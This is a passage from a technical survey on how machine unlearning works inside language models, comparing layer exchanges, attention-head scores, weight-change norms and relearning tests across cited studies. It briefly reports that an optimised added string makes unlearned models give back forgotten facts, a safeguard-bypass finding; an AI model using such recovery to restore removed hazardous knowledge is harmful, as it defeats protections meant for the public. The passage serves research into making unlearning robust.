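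### Tests without the original model can disagree

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked such tests on models where the location of the unlearning was known. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birthplaces of 108 invented people, then used NPO to make the models forget 48 of the birthplaces. In some versions NPO could change only the last layer, and in others only about the last quarter of the layers. The other layers were frozen, so they still held everything they had encoded about the birthplaces.

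The table gives each test's AUC for telling the versions with frozen layers apart from a retrained model, where 0.5 is chance:

| Test | AUC for models with frozen early layers |
| --- | --- |
| Answers to the original and reworded questions | 0.51–0.58 |
| Linear probe at the last layer | 0.81–0.89 |
| Logit lens in the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 |

In the relearning test, Kaleem trained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half. All three internal tests detected the surviving knowledge, which was not apparent from the models' answers.

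The tests disagreed about models whose unlearning was not confined to the last layers. In Qwen, after ordinary NPO or RMU, the probes found little more knowledge than in the retrained model, with scores of 0.50 to 0.62. Relearning still distinguished both from the retrained model, at about 0.6 for NPO and 0.82 for RMU. A probe that works when the early layers are frozen can evidently miss knowledge when unlearning has changed the hidden states from which it could previously be read.

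The logit lens gave some indication of where unlearning acts. With NPO, the correct city scored lower than in the retrained model throughout the upper half of the network, so the suppression started well before the output. RMU left a partial trace of the city in the middle layers. Models unlearned with RMU also recovered the facts faster in the relearning test than those unlearned with any other method, which fits the layer exchanges in Zephyr. If undoing the change in one layer reverses most of RMU's effect, further training has little left to reverse. However, Kaleem's models are far smaller than Zephyr, and each fact is a single word.

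## Scoring individual attention heads

Exchanging layers can narrow the search to a few layers, but each layer contains many attention heads. Zephyr-7B, for example, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Researchers therefore compute a score for each head and arrange the scores in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Bright cells mark high scores. Seeing what unlearning changed also requires a grid for the original model, computed on the same prompts, because a head that is bright in the unlearned model's grid may have been just as bright before unlearning.

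### What a bright cell means

Each head combines information from earlier positions into a vector x. Its share of the attention layer's output matrix, W, turns x into the vector z = Wx, which the head adds to the residual stream. Researchers score heads in at least four ways, and a bright cell means something different in each:

- *Direct contribution* multiplies z by the model's final output matrix and reads off what the head itself adds to the answer's logit. A bright cell means that the head writes the answer. Effects that pass through later layers don't count.
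- *Ablation* removes z and records how far the answer's probability falls. A bright cell means that this model, on this prompt, depends on the head.
- *Patching* replaces z with the same head's output in the other model. A bright cell means that the difference between the two outputs matters, whether it comes from the head's own weights or from its input.
- *Weight change* measures how far training moved the head's matrices. A bright cell means only that they moved a lot.

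For patching, *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula for comparing two prompts. With two models in place of two prompts it becomes

recovery = (d(patched) − d(unlearned)) / (d(original) − d(unlearned))

where d is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. A score of 0 means that patching the head changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the original model's preference.

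Adding two heads to the Varga model shows how widely the four scores can differ. The first, in layer 14, adds 1 point directly to "Trieste", and unlearning doesn't change this head. Unlearning greatly changes the second, in layer 10, but that head outputs nothing on this prompt. The original model now gives "Trieste" 7 points and "Vienna" 4, and the unlearned model gives "Trieste" 3 and "Vienna" 4.

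| Head | Direct points for "Trieste", both models | Points lost if ablated in the unlearned model | Recovery if patched from the original | Weight change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Small |
| Layer 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Large |
| Layer 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

The layer-4 head causes all of the forgetting, but its cell in the direct grid is dark because its output affects "Trieste" only through the layer-9 MLP. The only bright cell in that grid belongs to the head that unlearning didn't change. Ablation ranks the layer-4 head first because the head still passes on a third of its old signal, so removing it makes the model forget more. That ranking is unrelated to the forgetting that unlearning caused.

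Researchers also compare attention patterns, the weights that each head gives to earlier positions. *SIEVE* (2026), an unlearning method for models that process both images and text, suppresses the values that heads copy. In the last two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the patterns after unlearning closely resembled the original model's. The paper presents this as a sign that the change is localised, but heads with similar patterns can still copy quite different values from the same positions.

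### Heads that still write the old answer

The most detailed head-level evidence on unlearned models comes from a study mainly about knowledge editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examines edits that seem to work and then fail. In its example, a model edited to name a new US president does so when it completes a plain sentence, but goes back to Joe Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

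They traced the failure to attention in the later layers. At the last position of the prompt, the logit lens showed certain late attention layers raising the probability of the old answer, while the MLPs lowered it. To find the heads responsible, they gave each one a score called the latent original probability of the head (LOPH):

LOPH = softmax(U · Wx), read at the old answer

where U is the model's final output matrix and softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. The score is the probability the old answer would have if this head's output were the whole residual stream.

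LOPH is a probability, so it behaves differently from a direct contribution in logits. The LLaMA3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If a head raises only the old answer and treats all other tokens alike, it must raise that answer's logit by about 9.6 to reach a LOPH of 0.1. If it raises twenty other tokens just as much, its LOPH can't exceed 0.05, however strongly it promotes the old answer. These figures use the formula as written, without rescaling the head's output vector. Users of the logit lens usually rescale the vector to a standard length first, in which case a head with a very small output could also score highly.

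Xie and colleagues selected the heads with a LOPH above 0.1, a threshold they chose as a compromise between missing important heads and including irrelevant ones. They set these heads' outputs to zero and ran the edited models on the prompts that bring back the old answer.

| Edited model | Editing method | Old answer, before → after | New answer, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-8B | ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
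| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 55.7% → 40.0% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 55.0% → 37.3% | 13.8% → 22.2% |

The effect is consistent across models, but the old answer is still more probable than the new one in every row. In the first row, the old answer lost 21.6 percentage points and the new answer gained only 4.2, so most of the lost probability went to other tokens. That could happen if the heads carried the old fact, or if zeroing a group of late heads made the model worse at finishing the sentence in general.

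A control with randomly chosen heads would help to separate these explanations, but Xie and colleagues don't report one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which patches heads to study how models pick up a rule from examples, uses two controls. The first repeats each patch with an equal number of random heads from outside the suspected group. The second uses outputs from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different words. An effect counts only if it is larger than in both controls.

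### Directions inside a head

Xie and colleagues then looked inside the selected heads with singular value decomposition. This splits a matrix into a set of fixed output directions, the left singular vectors, each paired with an input direction and a strength. A head's output becomes

z = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λᵣuᵣ

where the uᵢ are the output directions, which are the same for every prompt, and each coefficient λᵢ depends on the head's input. The structure is the same as in an MLP, with its value vectors and coefficients. A head in LLaMA3-8B has 128 such directions.

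They removed one direction at a time from z, recorded how far the head's latent probability for the old answer fell, and kept the 5% or 10% of directions with the largest effect. In one head in the last layer of LLaMA3-8B, the top 5% (about six directions) put the old answer among the five highest-scoring tokens in 63% of cases, and the new answer in 2%. In a head in layer 23, the figures were 6% and 0%, so passing the LOPH threshold didn't guarantee a readable answer. In the version edited with ROME, removing the top 10% of directions from the selected heads while the model ran lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6%.

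The study selected directions that promoted the old answer, so they were bound to favour it over the new one. This explains some of the result. Applying the same procedure to the new answer would show how large that bias is, and removing the same number of random directions would show how much of the drop is general damage. The study didn't run either control.

### The same analysis after unlearning

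For unlearning, Xie and colleagues took the first 50 targets in RWKU, a benchmark of facts about famous people, and trained a separate copy of LLaMA3.2-3B to forget each one by gradient ascent. They kept only questions that the unlearned model refused when asked plainly but gave the old answer to when an optimised string of characters was added at the end. That left 50 questions about 26 targets.

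On the questions with the added string, some heads still had a raised LOPH for the first token of the old answer, and most of these heads were in the later layers. The threshold this time was 0.02, not 0.1. Removing the top directions from the heads above it had a large effect:

| Directions removed | Probability of the old answer |
| --- | --- |
| None | 53.95% |
| Top 5% | 35.12% |
| Top 10% | 28.97% |

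The second cut removes almost half of the probability, compared with about a fifth in the edited LLaMA3-8B. The lower threshold may be one reason, because it admits more heads. Thresholds can also change how a whole map looks. *ReLearn* (2025) mapped the strongest internal connections in an original model and in versions unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO. At a threshold of 0.06, the three maps looked alike. At 0.08, the original model's map was empty, while the other two still contained connections tied to the phrasing of the questions.

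Xie and colleagues also report no controls using random heads or random directions here. The safest conclusion is that when the added string brings back the old answer, that answer passes through late attention heads, and that a small part of those heads' output contributes to it.

These heads therefore carry knowledge that survived unlearning, which is different from carrying out the forgetting. Every figure in the table comes from a prompt on which unlearning had failed, and removing the directions pushed the model further towards forgetting. If a head carried out the forgetting, removing it or restoring its original output would bring back the answer to the plain question, with no added string.

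LOPH is poorly suited to finding a head that suppresses the old answer. Suppose one late head lowers the old answer's logit by 5 and another is unaffected by the question. Both get a LOPH very close to zero, so both cells are dark. Plotting each head's signed contribution in logits would distinguish them.

Even a clearly negative cell has to be compared with the original model's grid, because ordinary models also have heads that work against the right answer. The best-known ones are in GPT-2 small and act on sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the next word should be "Rebecca". *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) describes *name movers*, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence and raise its logit, and *negative name movers*, which lower it. When Chhabra and colleagues trained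 the model to do this task better, the negative heads grew stronger along with the others. A researcher who saw only the trained model's grid could mistake these negative heads for an effect of unlearning.

### Scores learned before unlearning

Head scores can also guide unlearning instead of explaining it afterwards. At the AAAI conference in 2026, Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, presented ALMPU, which chooses heads by learning how much to rescale them. During selection, every weight of the original model stays fixed, and each head's output z becomes

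(1 + a) ⊙ z

where a is a list of trainable scaling factors, one for each coordinate of z, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Training adjusts the factors so that the model predicts the forget set *better*, with a penalty on the absolute size of every factor that pushes most of them towards zero. A head's score is the length of its list a.

A bright cell here means that rescaling the head helps the model predict hazardous text. The score is a length and has no sign, so a head that training would amplify can score the same as one it would damp. A head that already contributes as much as it usefully can may score low.

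Tian and Zhou's heatmap for Zephyr-7B is brightest in layers 5 to 9, and they conclude that the processing of harmful knowledge is localised there. But the layer labels stop at 14 and the model has 32 layers, so the heatmap doesn't show how the later half compares. The bright layers overlap those that RMU edits. This doesn't show that RMU works through these heads, because the scores describe the original model and RMU trains only MLP matrices in those layers.

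ALMPU then unlearns with RMU's loss while adding a trainable vector to the output of each selected head. Training adjusts these vectors to pull the model's answers back towards the original's, so the unlearning has to work despite them. This is meant to make relearning harder. Tian and Zhou tested it by training the unlearned models further on forget-set text, and compared the learned selection of heads with random selections from the layer that RMU targets. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers to the WMDP biology questions. The original model gets 35.4% wrong, and guessing would get 75% wrong.

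| Heads that receive a vector | Before relearning | After 25 examples | After 50 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest learned scores | 70.1 | 53.4 | 42.2 |
| A random quarter | 69.2 | 45.1 | 38.2 |
| A random half | 67.8 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| A random three quarters | 64.3 | 52.2 | 40.3 |
| All | 63.9 | 54.8 | 43.1 |

This comparison provides a kind of control that the study of edited models lacks, but it supports the scores only modestly. After relearning, using every head did slightly better than using the selected ones, though the selection interferes less with the initial unlearning. The selected heads did clearly better than a random quarter of the heads after 25 examples, but their lead over a random three quarters was 1.2 points, which could be chance. It is also unclear which of the random sets matches the learned set in size. Because all the sets came from one layer, the comparison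 doesn't test the bright band across layers 5 to 9.

### Head features as a test for unlearned data

If unlearning leaves a distinctive trace in certain heads, a classifier should be able to use those heads to recognise unlearned data. Munis, Sabato and colleagues tried this in *MALTO at SVELA*, for a challenge at EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. The organisers had trained Llama-3 models with one and three billion parameters on questions about invented people, then applied five unlearning methods. Competitors had to say whether each question belonged to the forget set, the retain set or neither.

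To choose heads cheaply, Munis and colleagues put an imaginary dial m on each one and computed how the prediction loss L responds to it:

importance = average of |m · ∂L/∂m|, counting only cases where ∂L/∂m is negative

A negative slope means that turning the head up would lower the loss, so turning it off should raise it. One forward and one backward pass per batch gives the slopes for all the heads. Because the slopes are measured at full strength, they only estimate what would happen if a head were removed. Sun and colleagues tested a similar shortcut for their weight exchanges. In the 3B model, it cut the time for a full set of head scores from 385 seconds to 4, and about two thirds of the top 20 heads stayed the same.

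Munis and colleagues kept the five most important heads per layer for each of the three groups. They measured how widely each of these heads spreads its attention and how strongly it concentrates on a single token. They then trained a small network to classify the questions from these measurements and others of whole layers, the change between layers and the output.

Macro F1, the challenge's measure, balances missed cases against false alarms within each group and averages over the groups. The classifier scored 0.336 for the 1B model and 0.353 for the 3B model when the task was to forget whole people, and about 0.32 to 0.33 when it was to forget single facts. These scores beat the organisers' baseline of 0.26 to 0.30. But a classifier that ignored the question and guessed each group as often as it occurs would score about 0.33, so the classifier detected a weak trace at best.

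The head features contributed little. In the 3B model, when the goal was to forget everything about a person, leaving them out improved the score for four of the five unlearning methods. For single facts the results were mixed, but leaving them out lowered the score more often than it raised it. Munis and colleagues suggest that specialised heads may hold details such as an email address. But the comparisons use only about 90 questions and most of the differences are small, so the suggestion needs a larger test.

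### How direct scores and ablations mislead

A head's direct contribution is calculated as if whatever it writes stays in the residual stream until the end. Later heads sometimes write the opposite and cancel it. In one four-layer transformer, six heads in a later layer together remove about 90% of what an early head writes. Suppose that in the Varga model an early head adds 3 points to "Trieste" as a side effect of recording word positions, and a later head subtracts them again. The direct grid would show one cell at +3 and another at −3, although they cancel out. Someone looking for the cause of the forgetting might mistake the later head for it. One check is to give the early head an unrelated text of the same length. If its direct score barely changes, the head isn't contributing any knowledge of Varga.

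Direct scores can also be too low because they miss indirect effects, as with Varga's layer-4 head. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used to map the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, can capture some of these effects. It replaces one head's output and holds every other head at its usual output, which blocks any route through another head. The version that measures the effect on the end of the residual stream leaves routes through MLPs open. Applied between the two Varga models, this version would capture the layer-4 head's full effect.

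Ablation captures a head's effects through every route, but other heads can compensate for the missing one. Ablating the main name movers in GPT-2 small, for example, causes *backup name movers* to start copying the name. Training can also change which heads are the backups. After Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the naming task, one former backup behaved like a main name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. An ablation grid made on the original model may therefore be out of date for the unlearned one.

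Scoring heads one at a time can miss a group of heads that matter only in combination. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested all 31 combinations of the five most important heads for several kinds of problem. One head dominated for arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, but the effect came from the five heads jointly for questions about digits in Llama-3-8B.

Zeroing heads puts the model in an unnatural state, and this is a greater problem when a researcher removes many heads at once. For example, a head may add roughly the same 5 units on every text and vary by only 1 unit with the content. Later layers have adapted to the constant part, so zeroing the head disturbs them far more than losing its information would. Chhabra and colleagues avoided this by replacing the head's output with its average, which keeps the constant part, but Xie and colleagues used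 zero.

Quirke also zeroed heads, but scored each one by the damage to the target prompts minus the largest damage to any other kind of prompt. A similar score for unlearning would subtract the damage to retain-set questions. A head with a high score may still not carry the specific content. In Qwen, one head was important for adding and subtracting clock times, and restoring its output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Quirke then moved its output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, which made the addition answer more likely, but output from another subtraction problem had a slightly larger effect. The head was carrying something general about the prompt, and a head that seems to hold an unlearned fact could be doing the same.

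### Patching single heads between models

The most direct test would run the unlearned model once for each head, replacing that head's output with its output from the original model and recording a recovery score. No published study appears to have done this. Hong and colleagues restored attention outputs by layer and found that restoring these outputs alone had a small effect, but this result doesn't show whether a few heads accounted for that effect.

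Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting*, patched single heads as part of an unlearning method, but within one model. They asked a model that processes images and text for a detail it should forget, such as a person's school, and then, in a second run, for another detail about the same person. They moved each head's output at the last position from the first run into the second and measured how much the logit of the unwanted detail rose. They used the head with the largest effect only to choose a layer, and the method then alters the whole hidden state at that layer. This measurement, made before any unlearning, shows where the detail is ready for use in the original model.

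Chhabra and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment when they fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences that repeat the wrong name ("Mark gave flowers to Mark"). Before fine-tuning, the right name led the wrong one by 3.55 points on average. After five passes through the data, it trailed by 11.06. They then copied each head's attention pattern from the corrupted model into the original to test whether that change alone could cause the damage. The largest effects were mostly in heads that already belonged to the name-copying mechanism. After fine-tuning, the main name movers promoted the wrong name and the negative name movers suppressed it.

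That is good evidence that training can break a behaviour by altering the heads that produced it, but it may not carry over to unlearning. The training taught a specific wrong answer, the task depends on copying a name from the prompt rather than recalling a fact, and the patches replaced only the attention patterns. This test would show almost no effect for a method like SIEVE, which changes what heads copy but not their attention patterns.

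Patching the full output would avoid that problem, but it would also give a head credit for changes in its input. To find out whether the head's own weights are responsible, a researcher would have to exchange those as well. This is difficult in recent Llama models, where several heads share the matrices that compute their keys and values. Sun and colleagues exchanged only the two matrices that belong to a single head. Patching outputs and exchanging weights could produce very different grids. In an RMU model, every head keeps its original weights, so restoring them would do nothing, while patching the outputs of heads after the edited layers might still bring some answers back.

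## Whether the size of a change shows its importance

Subtracting the original weights from the unlearned ones doesn't require running the model, unlike patching or exchanging its parts, which takes many runs. Many papers therefore plot how much each layer or head changed and assume that unlearning acts where the change is largest. In the Varga model, this method would pick out layer 12, which plays no part in the forgetting. Whether such plots are as misleading in real models depends on what they measure and how training produced the change.

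### What the plots measure

The *weight norm* of a matrix W in a single model is its length, ‖W‖ = √(Σ Wᵢⱼ²). Comparing the original and unlearned models requires the norm of the difference, ‖ΔW‖, where ΔW is the unlearned matrix minus the original. The distance a head, a layer or the whole model has moved is the square root of the sum of its squared weight differences.

Where unlearning trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), as ELM does, each adapter consists of two thin matrices A and B. The model adds their scaled product to W, so the size of the change is

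‖ΔW‖ = (α/r) · ‖BA‖

where r is the number of rows in A and α is a constant that the experimenter chooses. The norms of A and B on their own mean little, because making A ten times larger and B ten times smaller leaves the product the same.

The *activation norm* is the length ‖h‖ of a hidden state or of a component's output, and the corresponding difference between two models is ‖h′ − h‖. Both measures depend on the prompt, unlike the weight measures. For example, RMU's jump in hidden-state length appears on hazardous text.

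The raw total change tends to be larger in large matrices, because they have more entries, and in late layers, because the residual stream usually has a larger norm there. Dividing by the number of weights or by the original norm corrects for this, but it can also change the ranking.

### The gradient times the change

Let m be the lead of the right answer, meaning its logit minus the logit of the best wrong answer. The first-order approximation that Xu and colleagues applied to log-probabilities also gives the effect of a small weight change δ on m:

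g · δ = ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos φ

where g is the gradient of m and φ is the angle between g and δ. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is only one of three factors. For a single matrix with input x, the same term becomes

g · δ = uᵀ ΔW x

where u measures how strongly m responds to each coordinate of the matrix's output. A changed weight therefore matters only if its input is active on this prompt and the answer depends on its output.

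We can write the part of the Varga model that turns her identity into points for "Trieste" as a matrix with two inputs and two outputs. On this prompt, the input for Varga's identity is 3, and the other input, which responds to recipes, is 0. One output adds points to "Trieste", and the other writes in a direction that no later layer reads. The weight from identity to "Trieste" is 2, so "Trieste" gets 3 × 2 = 6 points and leads "Vienna" by 2.

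| Weight changed | Size of the weight change | Change in the matrix's output | Lead of "Trieste" afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity to "Trieste", lowered by 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Recipes to "Trieste", lowered by 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Identity to the unread direction, raised by 10 | 10 | 30 | 2 |

Only the smallest weight change makes the model answer "Vienna", so ranking the changes by size would put it last. Ranking them by activation norm wouldn't put it first either, because the largest change in output comes from the last row.

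In real architectures, large weight changes can have no effect on the output. In a LLaMA MLP, doubling the up-projection matrix and halving the down-projection matrix, which holds the value vectors, gives exactly the same output on every prompt. Training is unlikely to make that particular change, but it shows that models with weights of different sizes can compute the same function.

The angle between a weight change and the gradient matters most in large models. With a billion weights, a change in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.00003 with any given gradient. A change of the same size with a cosine of 0.01 would have about 300 times the effect.

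Size is a good guide to importance after a single step of plain gradient descent on m. Each layer's change δ is then −η times its gradient, where η is the learning rate, so its effect on m is −‖δ‖²/η, and the layers that moved most also matter most. But language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by nearly the same amount, however small the gradient. Unlearning also takes many steps, and the retain-set loss moves weights for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

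The first-order formula holds only for small changes, and it treats the effect of changing several layers as the sum of their separate effects. It therefore cannot describe RMU's edit to Zephyr-7B, whose three changed layers work only in combination. Averaging the gradient along the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones makes the formula exact for the total effect, but each layer's share then depends on how the other layers change along that line.

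### Activation size and sensitivity

A similar formula applies to features, which researchers extract with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few fixed directions chosen from thousands. Each direction is a feature, and its activation f is the amount of that direction in the hidden state. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) derives how much the model's output changes when a feature's activation goes to zero.

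They assume that the output follows a normal distribution with a fixed variance σ², and that each unit of activation moves its mean by a fixed vector u. Removing the feature then moves the mean by f·u. The gap between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Averaging over a dataset gives

influence = (‖u‖² / 2σ²) · average of f²

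Suppose one feature has an activation f of 10 and a sensitivity ‖u‖ of 0.1, while another has an activation of 1 and a sensitivity of 2. The products f²‖u‖² are 1 and 4, so the second feature has four times the influence of the first, even though its activation is a tenth as large.

Muhamed and colleagues use a feature's squared activation as a stand-in for its influence. Their method first selects features with a high ratio of forget-set to retain-set scores. This comparison is sound if a feature's sensitivity is assumed to be the same on both datasets, because the sensitivity then cancels in the ratio. The method then ranks the selected features by forget-set score alone, which doesn't correct for differences in sensitivity between features.

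The assumptions are strong, since a language model outputs probabilities for tokens and a feature may have different effects in different contexts. Muhamed and colleagues also prove that squared activation is proportional to a kind of Fisher information, but that quantity concerns how well the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state, not what the model answers. (Fisher information about the model's own predictions did poorly in Lee and colleagues' test for leftover knowledge.)

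On the WMDP biology questions that Gemma-2-2B had answered correctly regardless of the order of the options, holding the chosen features at a large negative value cut accuracy to 29.6%, while RMU cut it to 50%. This shows that some of the chosen features matter, but not that the most active ones matter most.

### Which layers and methods change most

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) plots the LoRA norm for each layer of three models that process images and text: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. The researchers trained each model to stop answering harmful requests, once with text data and once with image data, and changed only its language-model part in both cases. Layers 24 to 31 changed disproportionately in all three models.

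The text and image profiles had similar shapes, with correlations from 0.55 in LLaVA to 0.71 in IDEFICS. Balaji and colleagues call them "strikingly similar", but at these correlations one profile accounts for only about 30% to 50% of the variation in the other.

The effects differed more clearly. After text unlearning, a safety classifier flagged fewer than 0.5% of the answers to harmful requests shown as images. After image unlearning, it flagged 13.9% of LLaVA's answers to harmful text, 9.7% of IDEFICS's and 2.8% of InstructBLIP's. These two sets of results came from different test sets, and the text set had only 72 prompts, so 13.9% is ten answers.

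Two updates to layer 28 can have the same norm but point in unrelated directions or change different heads. The norms therefore don't justify Balaji and colleagues' inference that the explanation cannot lie in where the weights changed. Measuring the cosine between the text and image updates, matrix by matrix, would show whether training made the same change both times.

A small activation change also had a large effect in LLaVA. Text unlearning cut the success rate of harmful image requests from 86% to 1%, but the CKA similarity between hidden states for harmful images before and after unlearning was 0.95.

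Unlearning methods don't rank consistently by how much they change a model. In an informal test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RMU changed the weights least on average, gradient difference changed them somewhat more, and SimNPO changed them three to four times as much as RMU. But *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) found that RMU moved Llama-3.2-1B further than gradient difference did (1.26 versus 0.77) when the task was to forget 20 TOFU authors.

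RMU trained only a few layers of Zephyr-7B. It moved the model by 4.7 and lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 44.6% to 27.0%. Two methods that set selected weights to zero moved the model by about 50 but lowered accuracy only to 34.4% and 41.4%.

### Changes of the same size in random directions

Chen and colleagues also added random noise to every MLP weight of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table compares this with RMU on the same model.

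| Change | Distance from the original | Cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 26 | 47.9% | 78.2% |
| Weaker noise | 202 | 58.2% | 77.8% |
| Stronger noise | 404 | 56.2% | 74.0% |

The stronger noise moved the model about 15 times as far as RMU but removed only a fifth as much of the targeted accuracy. It moved the model farther partly because it changed about ten billion weights, while RMU trained one matrix in each of three layers, about 210 million weights. Per weight, RMU's change was about 0.0018 and the weaker noise was 0.002. The weaker noise therefore changed RMU's three matrices slightly more than RMU did, and changed every other MLP matrix as well, but accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Since both changed those three matrices by about the same amount, the difference in their effect on accuracy must come from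 the direction of the change.

Sharma and Trivedi ran a similar control on hidden states. The chat version of Llama-2-7B refused 97% of harmful requests. Replacing its hidden states after layer 10 with those of the pretrained version lowered refusals to 28%, although 38% of the responses were no longer real attempts at an answer. Adding noise of the same magnitude as the difference between the two versions left refusals at 98%, and adding a randomly rotated copy of the difference left them at 96%.

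They also moved the hidden states only part of the way towards the pretrained model's. Refusals had not changed at the halfway point, and most of the drop in refusals came in the last quarter of the distance. So even when the change was in the right direction, its effect was far from proportional to its size.

### Predicting the depth at which behaviour flips

If the size of a change marked its importance, the size of the change in each layer should at least predict how many original layers are needed to undo a behaviour. Sharma and Trivedi tested this on six pairs of models before and after fine-tuning. The behaviours were refusing harmful requests, declining power, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), giving true answers and completing everyday scenarios. These are alignment behaviours, not unlearned knowledge, so the test applies to unlearning only by analogy.

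For 29 combinations of model pair and behaviour, they compared the flip depth with four statistics:

| Statistic | Rank correlation with flip depth |
| --- | --- |
| Layer after the largest weight change | 0.35 |
| Depth that divides the total weight change in half | 0.32 |
| Layer where the hidden-state difference bends sharply upwards | −0.02 |
| Layer where that difference is most alike across prompts | −0.01 |

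None of the correlations was statistically significant, but a moderate link with weight changes remains possible. With 29 points, a measured correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.6, and the points are not independent, because all the behaviours of one pair share the same weights.

Results from individual models are stronger evidence against the profiles. In Tülu-3-8B, restoring the first quarter of the layers was enough to flip sycophancy, while refusal fell halfway only at about 88% of the depth, so a single weight profile cannot predict both. The profiles are also nearly flat. In Llama-2-7B, 79% of the weight change lies after the first quarter of the layers, 54% after the middle and 27% after the third quarter, while an even spread would give 75%, 50% and 25%.

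Exchanging layers between SimNPO and the original model showed that flip depth is an imperfect measure of where unlearning acts. A statistic that fails to predict flip depth could still help identify which layers cause the unlearning. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the size of each layer's change with the effect of restoring that layer alone.

### Distance and resistance to relearning

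The best evidence that size shows importance concerns a different outcome: whether forgotten material returns after more training. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied this in small image classifiers, which are practical to retrain from scratch. They made a ResNet-18 network unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Its accuracy on these pictures fell to about 50%, close to that of a retrained network. For several unlearning methods, further training on the retain set alone restored accuracy to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at about 50%.

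The methods that failed in this way had moved the weights only a short distance. Methods that penalised large weights had moved them further and were more resistant. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed two methods to increase the distance. One added noise to all the weights and then repaired the network by training it on the retain set, and the other rewarded distance directly in the loss. Both resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods.

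The experimenters controlled the distance, so this is more than a correlation, but it doesn't show that distance itself gives the protection. Noise may destroy the memory of unusual pictures throughout the network, and training on the retain set can then restore only what that set covers. Distance would then be a by-product of how much the noise had destroyed. The most resistant networks were also the least accurate on new images, which fits this explanation.

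Siddiqui and colleagues also tested whether accuracy collapses anywhere along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights. If it does, a barrier separates the two models. A method that created a large barrier but moved the weights only a short distance resisted relearning less well, so they consider distance the more reliable sign of resistance.

In language models, the barrier seems to carry little information. Chen and colleagues found no barrier for 42 unlearned versions of a small Llama model. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) found that models in the same low-loss region can still differ substantially on measures of privacy.

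### Which weights moved

Chen and colleagues dispute that distance is enough. They relearned unlearned language models for one pass on the forget and retain sets together, and measured *extraction strength*. This is 1 minus the share of an answer that a prompt must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B and 20 TOFU authors:

| Model | Distance from the original | Extraction strength before relearning | After relearning |
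| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 3.3 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Gradient difference | 0.8 | 0.082 | 0.512 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.096 | 0.396 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 0.056 | 0.701 |
| Selective Pruning | 120 | 0.131 | 0.275 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 111 | 0.062 | 0.121 |

Both pruning methods zero out weights that seem more important for the forget set than for the retain set. Chen and colleagues developed one of them, Forget-Retain Pruning. The pruned models moved very far and recovered less than the other unlearned models, which fits the findings on image classifiers. But the retrained model moved only 3.3 and recovered almost nothing. Selective Pruning moved its model 36 times as far, yet that model was far more vulnerable to relearning.

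Chen and colleagues propose measuring where the change falls instead. For each weight they compute two importance scores,

F = |W| · x(forget) / x(retain),  R = |W| · x(retain) / x(forget)

where x is the typical size of the weight's input on each dataset. Their score, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap, is

FRAG = cos(F, ΔW²) − cos(R, ΔW²)

The measure is high if the squared changes fall mainly on weights whose inputs are active on the forget set and inactive on the retain set. A weight's gradient contains its input as a factor, so training on retain data barely changes a weight whose input is inactive on that data, and an earlier change to it remains. This argument is weaker if the relearning data includes the forget set, because those examples activate the inputs again.

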